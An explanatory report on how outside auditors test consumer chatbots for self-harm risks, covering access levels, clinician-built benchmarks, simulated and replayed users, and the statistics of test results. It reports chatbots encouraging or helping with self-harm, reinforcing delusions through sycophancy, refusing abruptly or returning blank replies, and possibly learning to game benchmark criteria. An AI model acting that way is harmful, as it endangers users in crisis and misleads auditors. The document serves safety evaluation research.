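# Auditor access to proprietary chatbots: testing for harms such as encouraging self-harm

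## What is an auditor of a chatbot trying to find out, and what can be opened to them?

An AI chatbot is a consumer product built around a large language model, a network that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that train and run these models, called developers, keep them private, along with most of the training data and safety filters. An auditor is a person or body outside the developer that tests or inspects such a system and reports on it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence, evaluating it and reporting the results to stakeholders. In an audit for self-harm risks, the evidence concerns how the chatbot responds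 to users in distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that the estimate may change because these chats are rare and hard to detect. Bentley and colleagues (2026) put the number at roughly 1.2 million people a week.

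The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025 (Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend (Chatterjee, 2026, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*). By August 2026, OpenAI, Google and others faced multiple lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with AI systems, and Florida had also sued OpenAI (Axios, 2026, *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*).

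### The path of one message

Suppose a user hints, late in a long conversation, at being a burden to their family. The response the user gets depends on a chain of components, and the model is only one of them. The chain described here is a composite, because developers publish only parts of their designs and a given product may not have every stage.

A safety filter may read the message first. This is a classifier, usually a small model that sorts text into categories, separate from the model that writes the replies. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four consumer chatbots and found that Meta AI's filter stopped harmful requests before its model could answer, though bluntly. Such a filter can catch an overt request but may miss an oblique remark, and a very sensitive setting will turn away people who only wanted to talk.

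The app then adds text that the user did not write. This includes the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic publishes Claude's, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations. The added text may also include memory of earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that record warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones, for a limited time. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that memory can also do harm by reinforcing a delusion from one chat to the next.

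Next, the product may select which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, whichever model the user had picked. If the router fails to detect the hint about being a burden, the ordinary model replies.

Most of the harm can arise in the reply itself. Developers train the model to prefer some answers over others. OpenAI, for instance, trains ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. A second filter may then check the draft. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and logged-out users. The company conceded that some content had got through,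 usually because the classifier rated its severity too low.

The last component is the crisis banner, a notice with helpline numbers. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system produces the banner in Claude's app. Once shown, the banner does not reappear for about two hours, so an auditor who sees no second banner in that time cannot conclude that detection failed. Because the banner and the reply come from different systems, a user could also see a helpline number above a harmful answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a further stage for adults who opt in, in which trained staff review a flagged conversation and may send a brief notice to a person the user has nominated.

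Software can also reach the same models through the developer's programming interface, or API, often without the app's instructions, memory or banner. A test through the API may therefore examine something quite different from a test of the app, even though both have the same brand name. Mökander and colleagues distinguish between audits of the model, audits of applications that use it, and audits of how the developer governs itself.

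### What counts as a failure

Clinicians distinguish suicidal behaviour from non-suicidal self-injury, which involves no intent to die but is associated with a higher risk of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz treat the two together because they often occur in the same people and because an AI system has trouble telling whether someone intends to die. For both, an auditor may look for several kinds of failure, and a chatbot that rarely makes one kind can still often make another.

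The most obvious harm is encouragement, where the chatbot endorses a wish to die or to self-injure, or argues against getting help. Axios reported that Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in suicidal, psychotic or manic states and found far less explicit encouragement from today's leading models than from their predecessors.

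Practical help is a separate concern, covering both information about methods and tasks that contain no such information. Transluce found most models too willing to assist with farewell notes or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. A model may give this help kindly and include a helpline number. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) therefore measures safety by whether a reply enables harm, not by its warmth.

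A chatbot can also miss signs that a user is at risk, because people often express distress indirectly, such as by talking about being a burden or not belonging anywhere. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 assessment in which Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and media, found that leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit crisis messages but still missed warning signs spread across a longer conversation.

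An auditor also wants to know whether a chatbot reinforces hopelessness or delusion. Models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which is called sycophancy, and this agreement can deepen despair without any mention of self-harm. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built tests from real transcripts to study "delusional spirals", in which troubling behaviour by the person and by the model reinforce each other over time.

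A chatbot can also fail people by being too cautious. If it breaks off the conversation and displays a phone number, a test that counts only harmful text will give it full marks. Yet Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, note that a person may experience outright refusal as invalidating. Clinicians work with the patient on a written safety plan or put them directly in touch with the next source of care, and a phone number alone does neither. Some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in hospital, so they may stop looking for help after an abrupt referral. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues in which few of six models kept the conversation open.

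### Why this is harder to test than a banned topic

An auditor can test a ban by asking for the forbidden content and counting how often the chatbot provides it, but testing for self-harm risks takes more than that because the same words may call for opposite responses. A student's question about suicide statistics deserves an answer, while the same question after an hour of despair may call for a different response. Anthropic divides its single-message tests into clearly concerning requests, benign ones such as prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. A model can fail by answering or by refusing, so an auditor has to count both kinds of failure.

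Chatbots can respond less safely as a conversation gets longer. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its newest models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages with clear risk. In conversations of several turns, the figure was 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5. The two tests differ in more than length, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, but OpenAI has also said that parts of its safety training may degrade as a chat grows.

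A chatbot's failures can also depend on how the user replies. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots and varied the teenager's responses within the same scenario. In the runs without special instructions about teenage users, when the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures to keep boundaries on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for more than four-fifths of the chatbots. Those subjects only border on self-harm, but an auditor who scripts a compliant user may miss failures that appear when the user pushes back.

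Even experts who can read the full conversation may disagree about what a good reply is. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 model replies against a shared rubric. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The scores ran from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each defended a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized cultural context, and adding more raters would not resolve that kind of difference.

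Other results look better. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies, but this is the percentage agreement on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable, which cannot be compared with a correlation. Much of the difficulty is in rating replies in the middle of the scale. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of the VERA-MH test, the most common rating from both the clinicians and the language model judge was "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm".

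The auditor also cannot check the verdict against what happened afterwards, and so has to judge the reply and infer the harm. Most tests use simulated users, and suicide is hard to predict even in real patients. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted it only marginally better than chance.

### What the developer can open

An auditor's access limits how many of these questions they can settle. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for information about how a developer built and runs the system.

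| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends messages and sees replies, nothing more | After many turns of indirect hints, does the reply acknowledge the risk? |
| Grey-box | Also some internal signals or settings, such as token probabilities or a version without filters | With the output filter off, does the model itself still withhold practical help? |
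| White-box | Can examine or modify the model's weights (its learned numbers) and internal activity | When a reply ignores a hint of suicidal intent, is there a trace of that hint inside the model? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, filter settings, internal test results, usage records | How severe must a message look before the filter acts, and how often did it act last month? |

Even a little extra access, such as to token probabilities, can help an auditor find rare harmful replies. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. If a harmful opening has a probability of one in a hundred, an auditor who sees only replies will see it about once in a hundred attempts, and may well stop before it appears. An auditor who also sees the probabilities can find it in a single run.

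Casper and colleagues stress that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. When the chatbot refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or was blocked by a filter that the developer could loosen a week later. White-box access allows stronger tests, including brief retraining to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. It does not include outside-the-box material, such as records of how many users saw a banner, and an auditor may have either without the other.

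The meaning of "grey-box" varies most. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to include classifier responses and the ability to retrain the model on the auditor's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs and system prompts without a view of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would call much of this outside-the-box access. An audit's label is therefore a poor guide to the auditor's access unless the auditor also lists what the developer provided.

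### Who does the testing

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. The developer's own staff do first-party audits, contractors do second-party audits, and organisations with no contractual tie to the developer do third-party audits.

Developers can run tests that nobody else can, because outsiders don't have their store of user conversations. Anthropic took real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users of older Claude models had shared through a feedback button, and had newer models continue them from partway through. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. But the company chose the cases, defined "appropriately" and decided what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which lists facilitation of self-harm among the risks that auditors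 should cover, argues that such self-assessment involves a structural conflict of interest. A contractor brings an outside perspective and sometimes clinical expertise, but is still paid by the developer.

Independent testers mostly work without internal access to the chatbot. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude through accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, on the app and the website, with free and paid plans and with memory on and off. It found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and did not give way when they pushed back. The testers did not need Anthropic's permission, but they saw only what a user sees.

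Developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. But if any contract disqualified an auditor as an independent third party, independent auditors would be permanently limited to black-box access. Brundage and colleagues instead ask for auditors who are free of commercial and political influence, disclose their financial ties and can set their own criteria. They also propose numbered levels so that readers know how much assurance an audit gives.

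## How do auditors test a chatbot with their own prompts?

An auditor without internal access can send a chatbot fixed messages, have a language model talk to it while playing a distressed person, or replay real people's chats with an AI system to see how a different model would have replied. The procedure is much the same in each case, and seemingly minor technical decisions can change the result a great deal.

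### From a concern to a score

The auditor first defines a behaviour narrowly enough that two people reading the same conversation could agree on whether it occurred. For example, "Does not ask about suicidal thoughts after the user hints at them" is specific enough, while "Responds badly to suicidal users" is too vague. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) restricted the first version of their test to suicidal thoughts because a narrow scope let them define more clearly what a safe reply contains.

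Clinicians then help to write the criteria. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from Scale AI, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For nearly all of the conversations, a language model drafted marking criteria from the clinician's notes, which the clinician then revised. The clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own. Each criterion describes one thing that a reply either does or doesn't do, and has a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, a reply that names a crisis line (weight 20) and acknowledges the person's fear (10) but does not ask whether they are safe right now (20) earns 30 out of 50, or 60%.

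The first draft of a test's criteria can affect the final version even after heavy revision. The drafting instructions listed safety disclaimers as one of seven dimensions of a good reply, so every conversation ended up with a criterion about disclaimers. The median model met only 8.3% of these criteria. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shortfall in every model's score therefore comes from the design of the test.

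Belli and colleagues arranged their criteria as a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most with a yes or no answer. In early versions, the automated judge (a language model that scores conversations) received the whole rubric at once and returned ratings that nobody could trace to a reason. The judge now answers one question at a time, starting with the most severe failure. When it finds a failure, it moves to the next dimension. A developer can therefore see which failure produced a bad rating, but does not get a full list of failures.

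The auditor next writes the prompts and sends each one several times, because a model's replies are partly random. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a message 5% of the time, an auditor has about a 14% chance of seeing that reply after sending the message three times, and a 64% chance after sending it 20 times. Rein and colleagues ran every test three times and set the "temperature", which controls the randomness, as low as each model allowed. A low temperature makes scores steadier but may hide replies that users would occasionally receive.

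Their 25 models produced more than 50,000 replies, too many for clinicians to read, so three language models judged every criterion and the majority decided. In conversations with several turns, the judges marked only the last reply, on the reasoning that advice from an earlier, abandoned reply doesn't help the user. If they had given credit for a criterion met in any reply, another 13.5% of the criteria would have counted as met.

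Finally, clinicians score a sample of the same replies so that the auditor can compare the judge's scores with theirs. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The DistressBench judges had a kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves.

### Fixed messages

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, tested ChatGPT with fixed messages in 2025. Its researchers invented three teenagers, one concerned with self-harm and suicide, one with eating disorders and one with drugs and alcohol, and wrote 60 prompts for them. They tried the prompts in ChatGPT itself and then sent each one to the API 20 times. They judged just over half of the 1,200 API replies harmful. Because they repeated each prompt, the result can't be due to a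 single bad reply they happened to catch. But they wrote the prompts to ask for harmful material, so the figure is weak evidence of how often teenagers receive such replies in ordinary use.

Researchers at Northeastern University tested six chatbots in the same year with multi-message scripts. Early in the script, the user stated an intention to self-harm or die, and the researchers checked whether the chatbot still took this into account later. Often it did not, and it provided information it should have withheld because of that intention. In 2026 the group extended its work to other mental health conditions.

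Both tests mainly checked for content that a chatbot should have withheld. DistressBench also scores replies on what they should contain, which is where most models lost points. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those on de-escalation (calming a crisis). Overall, the best model scored 88.4% and the median 71.4%. Reference replies that clinicians prepared with access to the criteria scored 98.7%.

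Across all 25 models, in 35.3% of the conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for, such as a particular crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. The usual fault was that the guidance was generic or incomplete. The other 5.5% offered no route to human help.

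The test also showed that one model returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a filter. A count of harmful replies would have recorded these failures as successes. The model returned blank replies in about a third of the conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but in under 1% of those about planning suicide.

Checklist scoring is biased toward longer replies, because they have more chances to satisfy an item. The highest-scoring model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 for models generally. A statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line or working through a safety plan takes words, but a person in crisis may not read a reply that long.

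There is also some doubt about whose standard should apply. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply beside one that satisfied a criterion theirs had missed, and asked which was better to send. Most of the lost marks were on criteria where the model could identify the satisfactory reply when shown the criterion, but still preferred its own. In some written justifications, the models defended the omission outright. The experiment can't determine whether the clinicians or the models had better judgement in these cases.

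Fixed messages give every model the same test, and an auditor can send them again later to see whether a newer model does better. But a scripted user cannot react to what the model says. In the longer DistressBench conversations, each model wrote its own replies but the user's next message stayed the same, so the team had to check that it would still make sense. Nearly all of those conversations had only three user messages.

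### Simulated users

VERA-MH replaces the script with a language model that plays the user and responds to the chatbot's replies. It comes from Spring Health (2026), which sells mental health services and so has a commercial interest in the standard people expect of chatbots. The company has made the test open source and in September 2026 invited public comment on another rubric about harm from others.

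The current version has 100 personas. Clinicians set 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk and 30 at low risk. The other 10 have no risk, so the auditor can check for false alarms. The designers randomly assigned other characteristics, including age, social isolation and how readily the person discloses suicidal thoughts. They left out race and withheld the personas' names from the language model that plays them, because it may otherwise play a stereotype.

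Early simulated users were unconvincing because they wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then told them to leave if they felt they would get nothing more of use, and many broke off in apparent frustration. The team recommends two conversations with each persona, each up to 30 turns long.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested an earlier version with ten personas in 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The automated judge rated half of the conversations as having high potential for harm because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 23.3% of conversations, the chatbot failed to offer mental health resources and encourage the user to turn to someone they trusted. It shared information about possible methods in only 2.2%.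 Like the DistressBench models, these chatbots failed mostly by omission.

Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians agreed with each other far more than the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, probably in part because the questions were narrower and the raters were trained. All six clinicians who took part worked for Spring Health, so the result shows that trained colleagues can apply the rubric consistently, but not that clinicians elsewhere would have chosen the same one.

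The simulated users were harder to control. Clinicians who read the conversations agreed with the level of suicide risk in the persona's instructions 72% of the time, and when they disagreed, they usually saw less risk. They agreed with how openly the user was meant to disclose suicidal thoughts only 37% of the time. This is a serious weakness because a chatbot is most likely to miss the risk in users who disclose little, and an auditor who asks for such a user may not get one.

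VERA-MH's personas are meant to behave like ordinary users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues instead told theirs to look for failures. Their test, SIM-VAIL, combines five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot, including reassurance, approval for a risky action, and having their suffering treated as admirable. They ran each of the resulting 30 profiles three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

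The simulated user had to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a reply that would count as a safety failure, and it could not ask directly for self-harm instructions. Each conversation ended when the chatbot gave such a reply, or after ten turns. An automated judge then scored 13 kinds of risk from 1 to 10, including poor responses to self-harm, encouragement of dependence on the chatbot and agreement with distorted beliefs.

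On the overall measure of concerning behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Since Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the team tested Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's original 3.02, but the two figures come from different judges, so the check is only partly reassuring.

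Results varied a lot between simulated users, which averages don't show. Concerning behaviour was most common with users who had psychosis or mania, and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Users with depression fell in between, but when they romanticised their suffering, the chatbots' replies shifted towards enabling self-harm. Psychologically healthy users with the same six aims got much safer replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's validation, which helps many people, can reinforce what makes a particular person vulnerable. A depressed user can therefore learn fairly little from a single ranking of chatbots.

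The judge agreed with clinicians less closely than in VERA-MH. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, its scores for individual replies correlated with the clinicians' scores at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians who rated the same reply. The clinicians rated 80% of the conversations as plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. One of the two lead researchers works for Microsoft, and the other is a paid consultant to its AI division. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

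Some more recent models have done very well with simulated users. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which differed in the instructions the model received and how much it reasoned before replying. Each configuration spoke with the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. The patients' problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes together. The best configurations scored above 95 out of 100 on a combined measure of how they handled risk, and the weakest scored 52.

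Almost all the models did well on clinical judgement, with an average score of 99.8. They differed much more in whether they explored the risk, for example by asking how immediate it was and what was keeping the person safe. Scores for this averaged 79.9, and the lowest was 22.1. VERA-MH's clinicians and judge had found the same weakness in older models. Extra instructions to behave therapeutically helped some weak models but made almost no difference on average, and more reasoning did not help on average either.

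K-Bench gives a much more favourable picture than SIM-VAIL, and it isn't possible to say exactly why. K-Bench tested newer models, and its patients were not trying to provoke a failure. The two tests also count different things. A chatbot can ask all the right questions about suicide and still encourage someone to depend on it. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treats typical users in crisis would give more weight to a test like K-Bench, while one looking for the worst a vulnerable user could meet would choose an adversarial test.

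Neither approach settles whether simulated people resemble real ones. Vowels and colleagues found substantial overlap between the language of their simulated patients and that of real people in 50 conversations with an AI system called Amanda. But the studies that supplied those conversations excluded people at risk, so the comparison covers only the patients who were not in danger. Two of the K-Bench researchers worked at the company Kivira Health, and one has since moved to OpenAI. To simulate users, Transluce drew on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real chats.

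### Replayed conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat transcripts rather than invented users. The transcripts came from 18 people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. The full collection has more than 390,000 messages, and most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The team cut the transcripts into extracts of up to 20 messages and kept 589 of them. To test a model, they show it an extract up to the user's first message, and the model writes a reply. They then show it the original chat up to the user's second message, including the original chatbot's reply, and the model writes another. They continue this way through the extract, never adding the tested model's own replies to the chat. An extract with ten user messages therefore gives ten separate tests of how the model would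 have replied at different points in a real person's conversation.

An automated judge scores 16 behaviours from 0 to 10, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings, helping with self-harm and discouraging self-harm. A cutoff turns each score into a yes or no. In earlier work by the same group, these verdicts matched those of human raters 77.9% of the time.

Models varied most in whether they discouraged harm, which included both self-harm and violence. GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original chats, 13.2% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 5.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A reply can fail to discourage harm without encouraging it, and active help with harm was much rarer, ranging from zero for some versions of GPT-5.4 to 11.6% for a version of Grok 4.20. Although Qwen3.5-9B hardly ever discouraged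 harm, it had the lowest rate of sycophancy of any model in the test.

Every model did better than the original chatbot on delusions, sycophancy, inappropriate intimacy and help with harm. Part of the apparent improvement comes from how the team chose the extracts. They picked ones in which something had gone wrong, so a second attempt would probably look better even with the same model. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original chats. It is fairer to compare new models with this second run, and GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is still a large improvement on it. The two GPT-4o figures may also differ because the original users had the consumer app, with its memory and hidden instructions, which the replay does not reproduce.

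Replay gives the auditor real language and real histories, which simulated users provide least reliably, but the user can't respond to the new model. The model also has to continue a conversation that a different chatbot mishandled, and it might never have reached that point by itself. Eighteen people cannot represent everyone at risk, and Moore and colleagues warn that a good result does not make a model clinically safe. OpenAI and Google partly funded the work.

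Privacy limits the method as well. Eight members of the team read the candidate extracts by hand to remove identifying details that software had missed. They could not do this reliably for much longer extracts, so they have kept those private. Outside auditors also depend on people being willing to share some of their most painful conversations.

### Why longer conversations reveal more failures

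Models in DistressBench scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several turns. Rein and colleagues do not claim that length caused the difference. The longer conversations may have described harder situations or may have been graded against more demanding criteria.

DelusionEval offers better evidence because the researchers could vary how much of the earlier chat a model saw before it replied. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the ordinary extract and 41.1% of the time when they saw another 350 earlier messages. Only some chats were long enough to supply that many messages, so the two figures may not cover the same cases. But after the researchers controlled for the chatbot's earlier behavior in the conversation, each additional 100 messages still lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four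 percentage points.

A chatbot's own earlier replies can also make its later ones less safe. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. They compared this with a continuation that kept the original reply. The chatbot's later replies were safer after the replacement, and the difference was still present five turns later. The difference was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but the replaced message must have caused it because it was the only one changed.

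Scores in SIM-VAIL also got worse as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. This is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because the simulated user was trying to make the chatbot fail and may have become better at it. The same caution applies to a set of 20 long conversations that accompanies DistressBench. Trained testers had about 40 exchanges per conversation with one of Google's smaller models, and 18 of the 20 contained at least one violation, most often flattery or excessive agreement.

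Some failures appear only across several messages. A user may mention giving up hope in one message and being alone that night in another, which suggest danger only when read together. Belli and colleagues point out that a reply can be acceptable once but harmful when the chatbot keeps repeating it to someone whose condition is getting worse. A judge that reads each reply separately would pass all of these replies.

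An auditor can be fairly confident that a long conversation ended badly, but much less confident about which reply caused the problem. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label individual turns, the clinicians' agreement was about 0.03, barely better than chance. Their agreement on the final replies of the same conversations was 0.64. The team withdrew its analysis of how safety changes from turn to turn.

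Most simulated conversations are still shorter than the ones that have caused concern. SIM-VAIL stops at 10 turns and K-Bench at 20, while some of the chats in DelusionEval ran to hundreds of messages. In K-Bench, a chatbot working through several problems sometimes hit the limit before reaching a safety plan or a referral. The judge then marked those items as not applicable, so the score doesn't measure how the chatbot would have handled them.

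### Secret and published prompts

When an auditor publishes a test, other people can check it, reuse it and argue with it, but developers can also train their models on it. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers crises as well as everyday difficulties, such as a strained relationship. OpenAI and its competitors can use the material to improve their models, which is one reason to publish it. But if a model's score then rises, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model has become better at supporting people or has learned this particular test.

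Developers have adopted tests of this kind. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), OpenAI's earlier and broader HealthBench is now the core of the health testing that several AI companies report for their own models. Sharing a test makes their reports easier to compare, but the test becomes less useful once the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. *HealthBench-Psych* found a statistical tie among the leading models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health.

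Training a model on a test can do harm if the test's criteria miss something that matters, because the model may learn whatever is easiest to score. DistressBench rewards replies that mention more things, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it write longer replies to people in crisis, whether or not this helped them. If the criteria captured everything that matters, learning to satisfy them would make the model safer.

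Vowels and colleagues keep the K-Bench patients, scoring examples and transcripts secret for this reason, and publish only the method and the scores. Other researchers have to trust the scores because they can't check them against the conversations. As a compromise, Rein and colleagues released half of their 718 conversations and kept a matching half private. If a future model does much better on the public half, it was probably trained on those conversations.

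VERA-MH is fully public, but it generates new conversations on every run, so a developer's model cannot memorise the dialogue. The developer can still train the model to satisfy the rubric. The designers partly intend this, because they want developers to use the results to fix specific faults.

Prompts also become less secret with use. Unless the auditor can run the model somewhere else, every test sends the secret prompts to the developer's servers, where the company could in principle recognise and keep them. Vowels and colleagues plan to add new and harder patients to K-Bench regularly, which should help with this problem. But changing the patients changes the test, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

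## How far can the scores be trusted?

Auditors test a chatbot in a few hundred or a few thousand conversations and use the results to estimate how it behaves in the millions that nobody tests. A sample of that size can easily miss a rare failure, and the judge can mislabel the failures that do appear. Even a large, well-judged sample may mislead if real users talk differently from the people in the test.

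### What a clean run rules out

If n independent conversations with a chatbot all go well, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, drops to 5%. After 3,000 clean conversations the bound is 0.1%, so the chatbot could still fail 1,000 times in a million conversations. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound only to about 0.16%.

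On ChatGPT, a failure rate of 0.1% can affect a lot of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, a number that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. If each of the 1.2 million had one such conversation a week, a 0.1% failure rate would affect 1,200 people a week. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same share of users would then be 1.35 million people, though the share may have changed.

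A filter that misses crises in only a small share of all sessions can also be missing a large share of the crises. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Ash's safety filter flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians confirmed that the app had responded correctly in all 76. A check of 1,200 random sessions found no crisis message that the filter had missed. By the rule of three, the filter missed a crisis in at most 0.25% of sessions, or about 19 of the 7,493. It could therefore have missed 19 crises while catching 76, which is one in five. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, so it can't show how the filter performs for them.

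### Why repeats count for less

The rule of three assumes that the conversations are independent, but most tests break this assumption by using each simulated user several times. If a chatbot handles one simulated user well, it will probably do so again, so a second conversation with that user adds less information than a conversation with a new one.

The design effect measures how much information is lost when conversations with the same persona are correlated. With m conversations per persona and a correlation of ρ between them, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 150 personas run 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 3,000 conversations then carry about as much information as 450 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures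 rises from 0.1% to nearly 0.7%.

Running each persona more times would hardly help, because with 150 personas and this correlation, the effective sample can never exceed 150/0.3 = 500. Adding new personas would help much more. The table applies the same assumed correlation to three of the tests described earlier, for a hypothetical chatbot that passes every conversation.

| Test | Conversations per chatbot | Effective sample | Upper bound on failure rate |
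|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 personas, once each | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 150 personas, 20 times each | 3,000 | about 450 | 0.7% |
| K-Bench: 200 patients, once each | 200 | 200 | 1.5% |
| VERA-MH: 100 personas, twice each | 200 | about 154 | 2% |
| SIM-VAIL: 30 profiles, three times each | 90 | about 56 | 5% |

These three tests can still find common weaknesses and compare chatbots on them, but the tests are far too small to show that a serious failure is rare.

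The correlation of 0.3 is only an assumption, and an auditor who sees no failures cannot check it. In practice it can be much higher. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked Ash and three OpenAI models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated six of the questions as very high risk. GPT-5.1 answered these six directly in 82 of 600 runs, and 81 of those 82 answers were to the same question. The correlation between runs of the same question was about 0.8. An auditor who had left out that question would have concluded that GPT-5.1 almost never answers very high risk questions directly.

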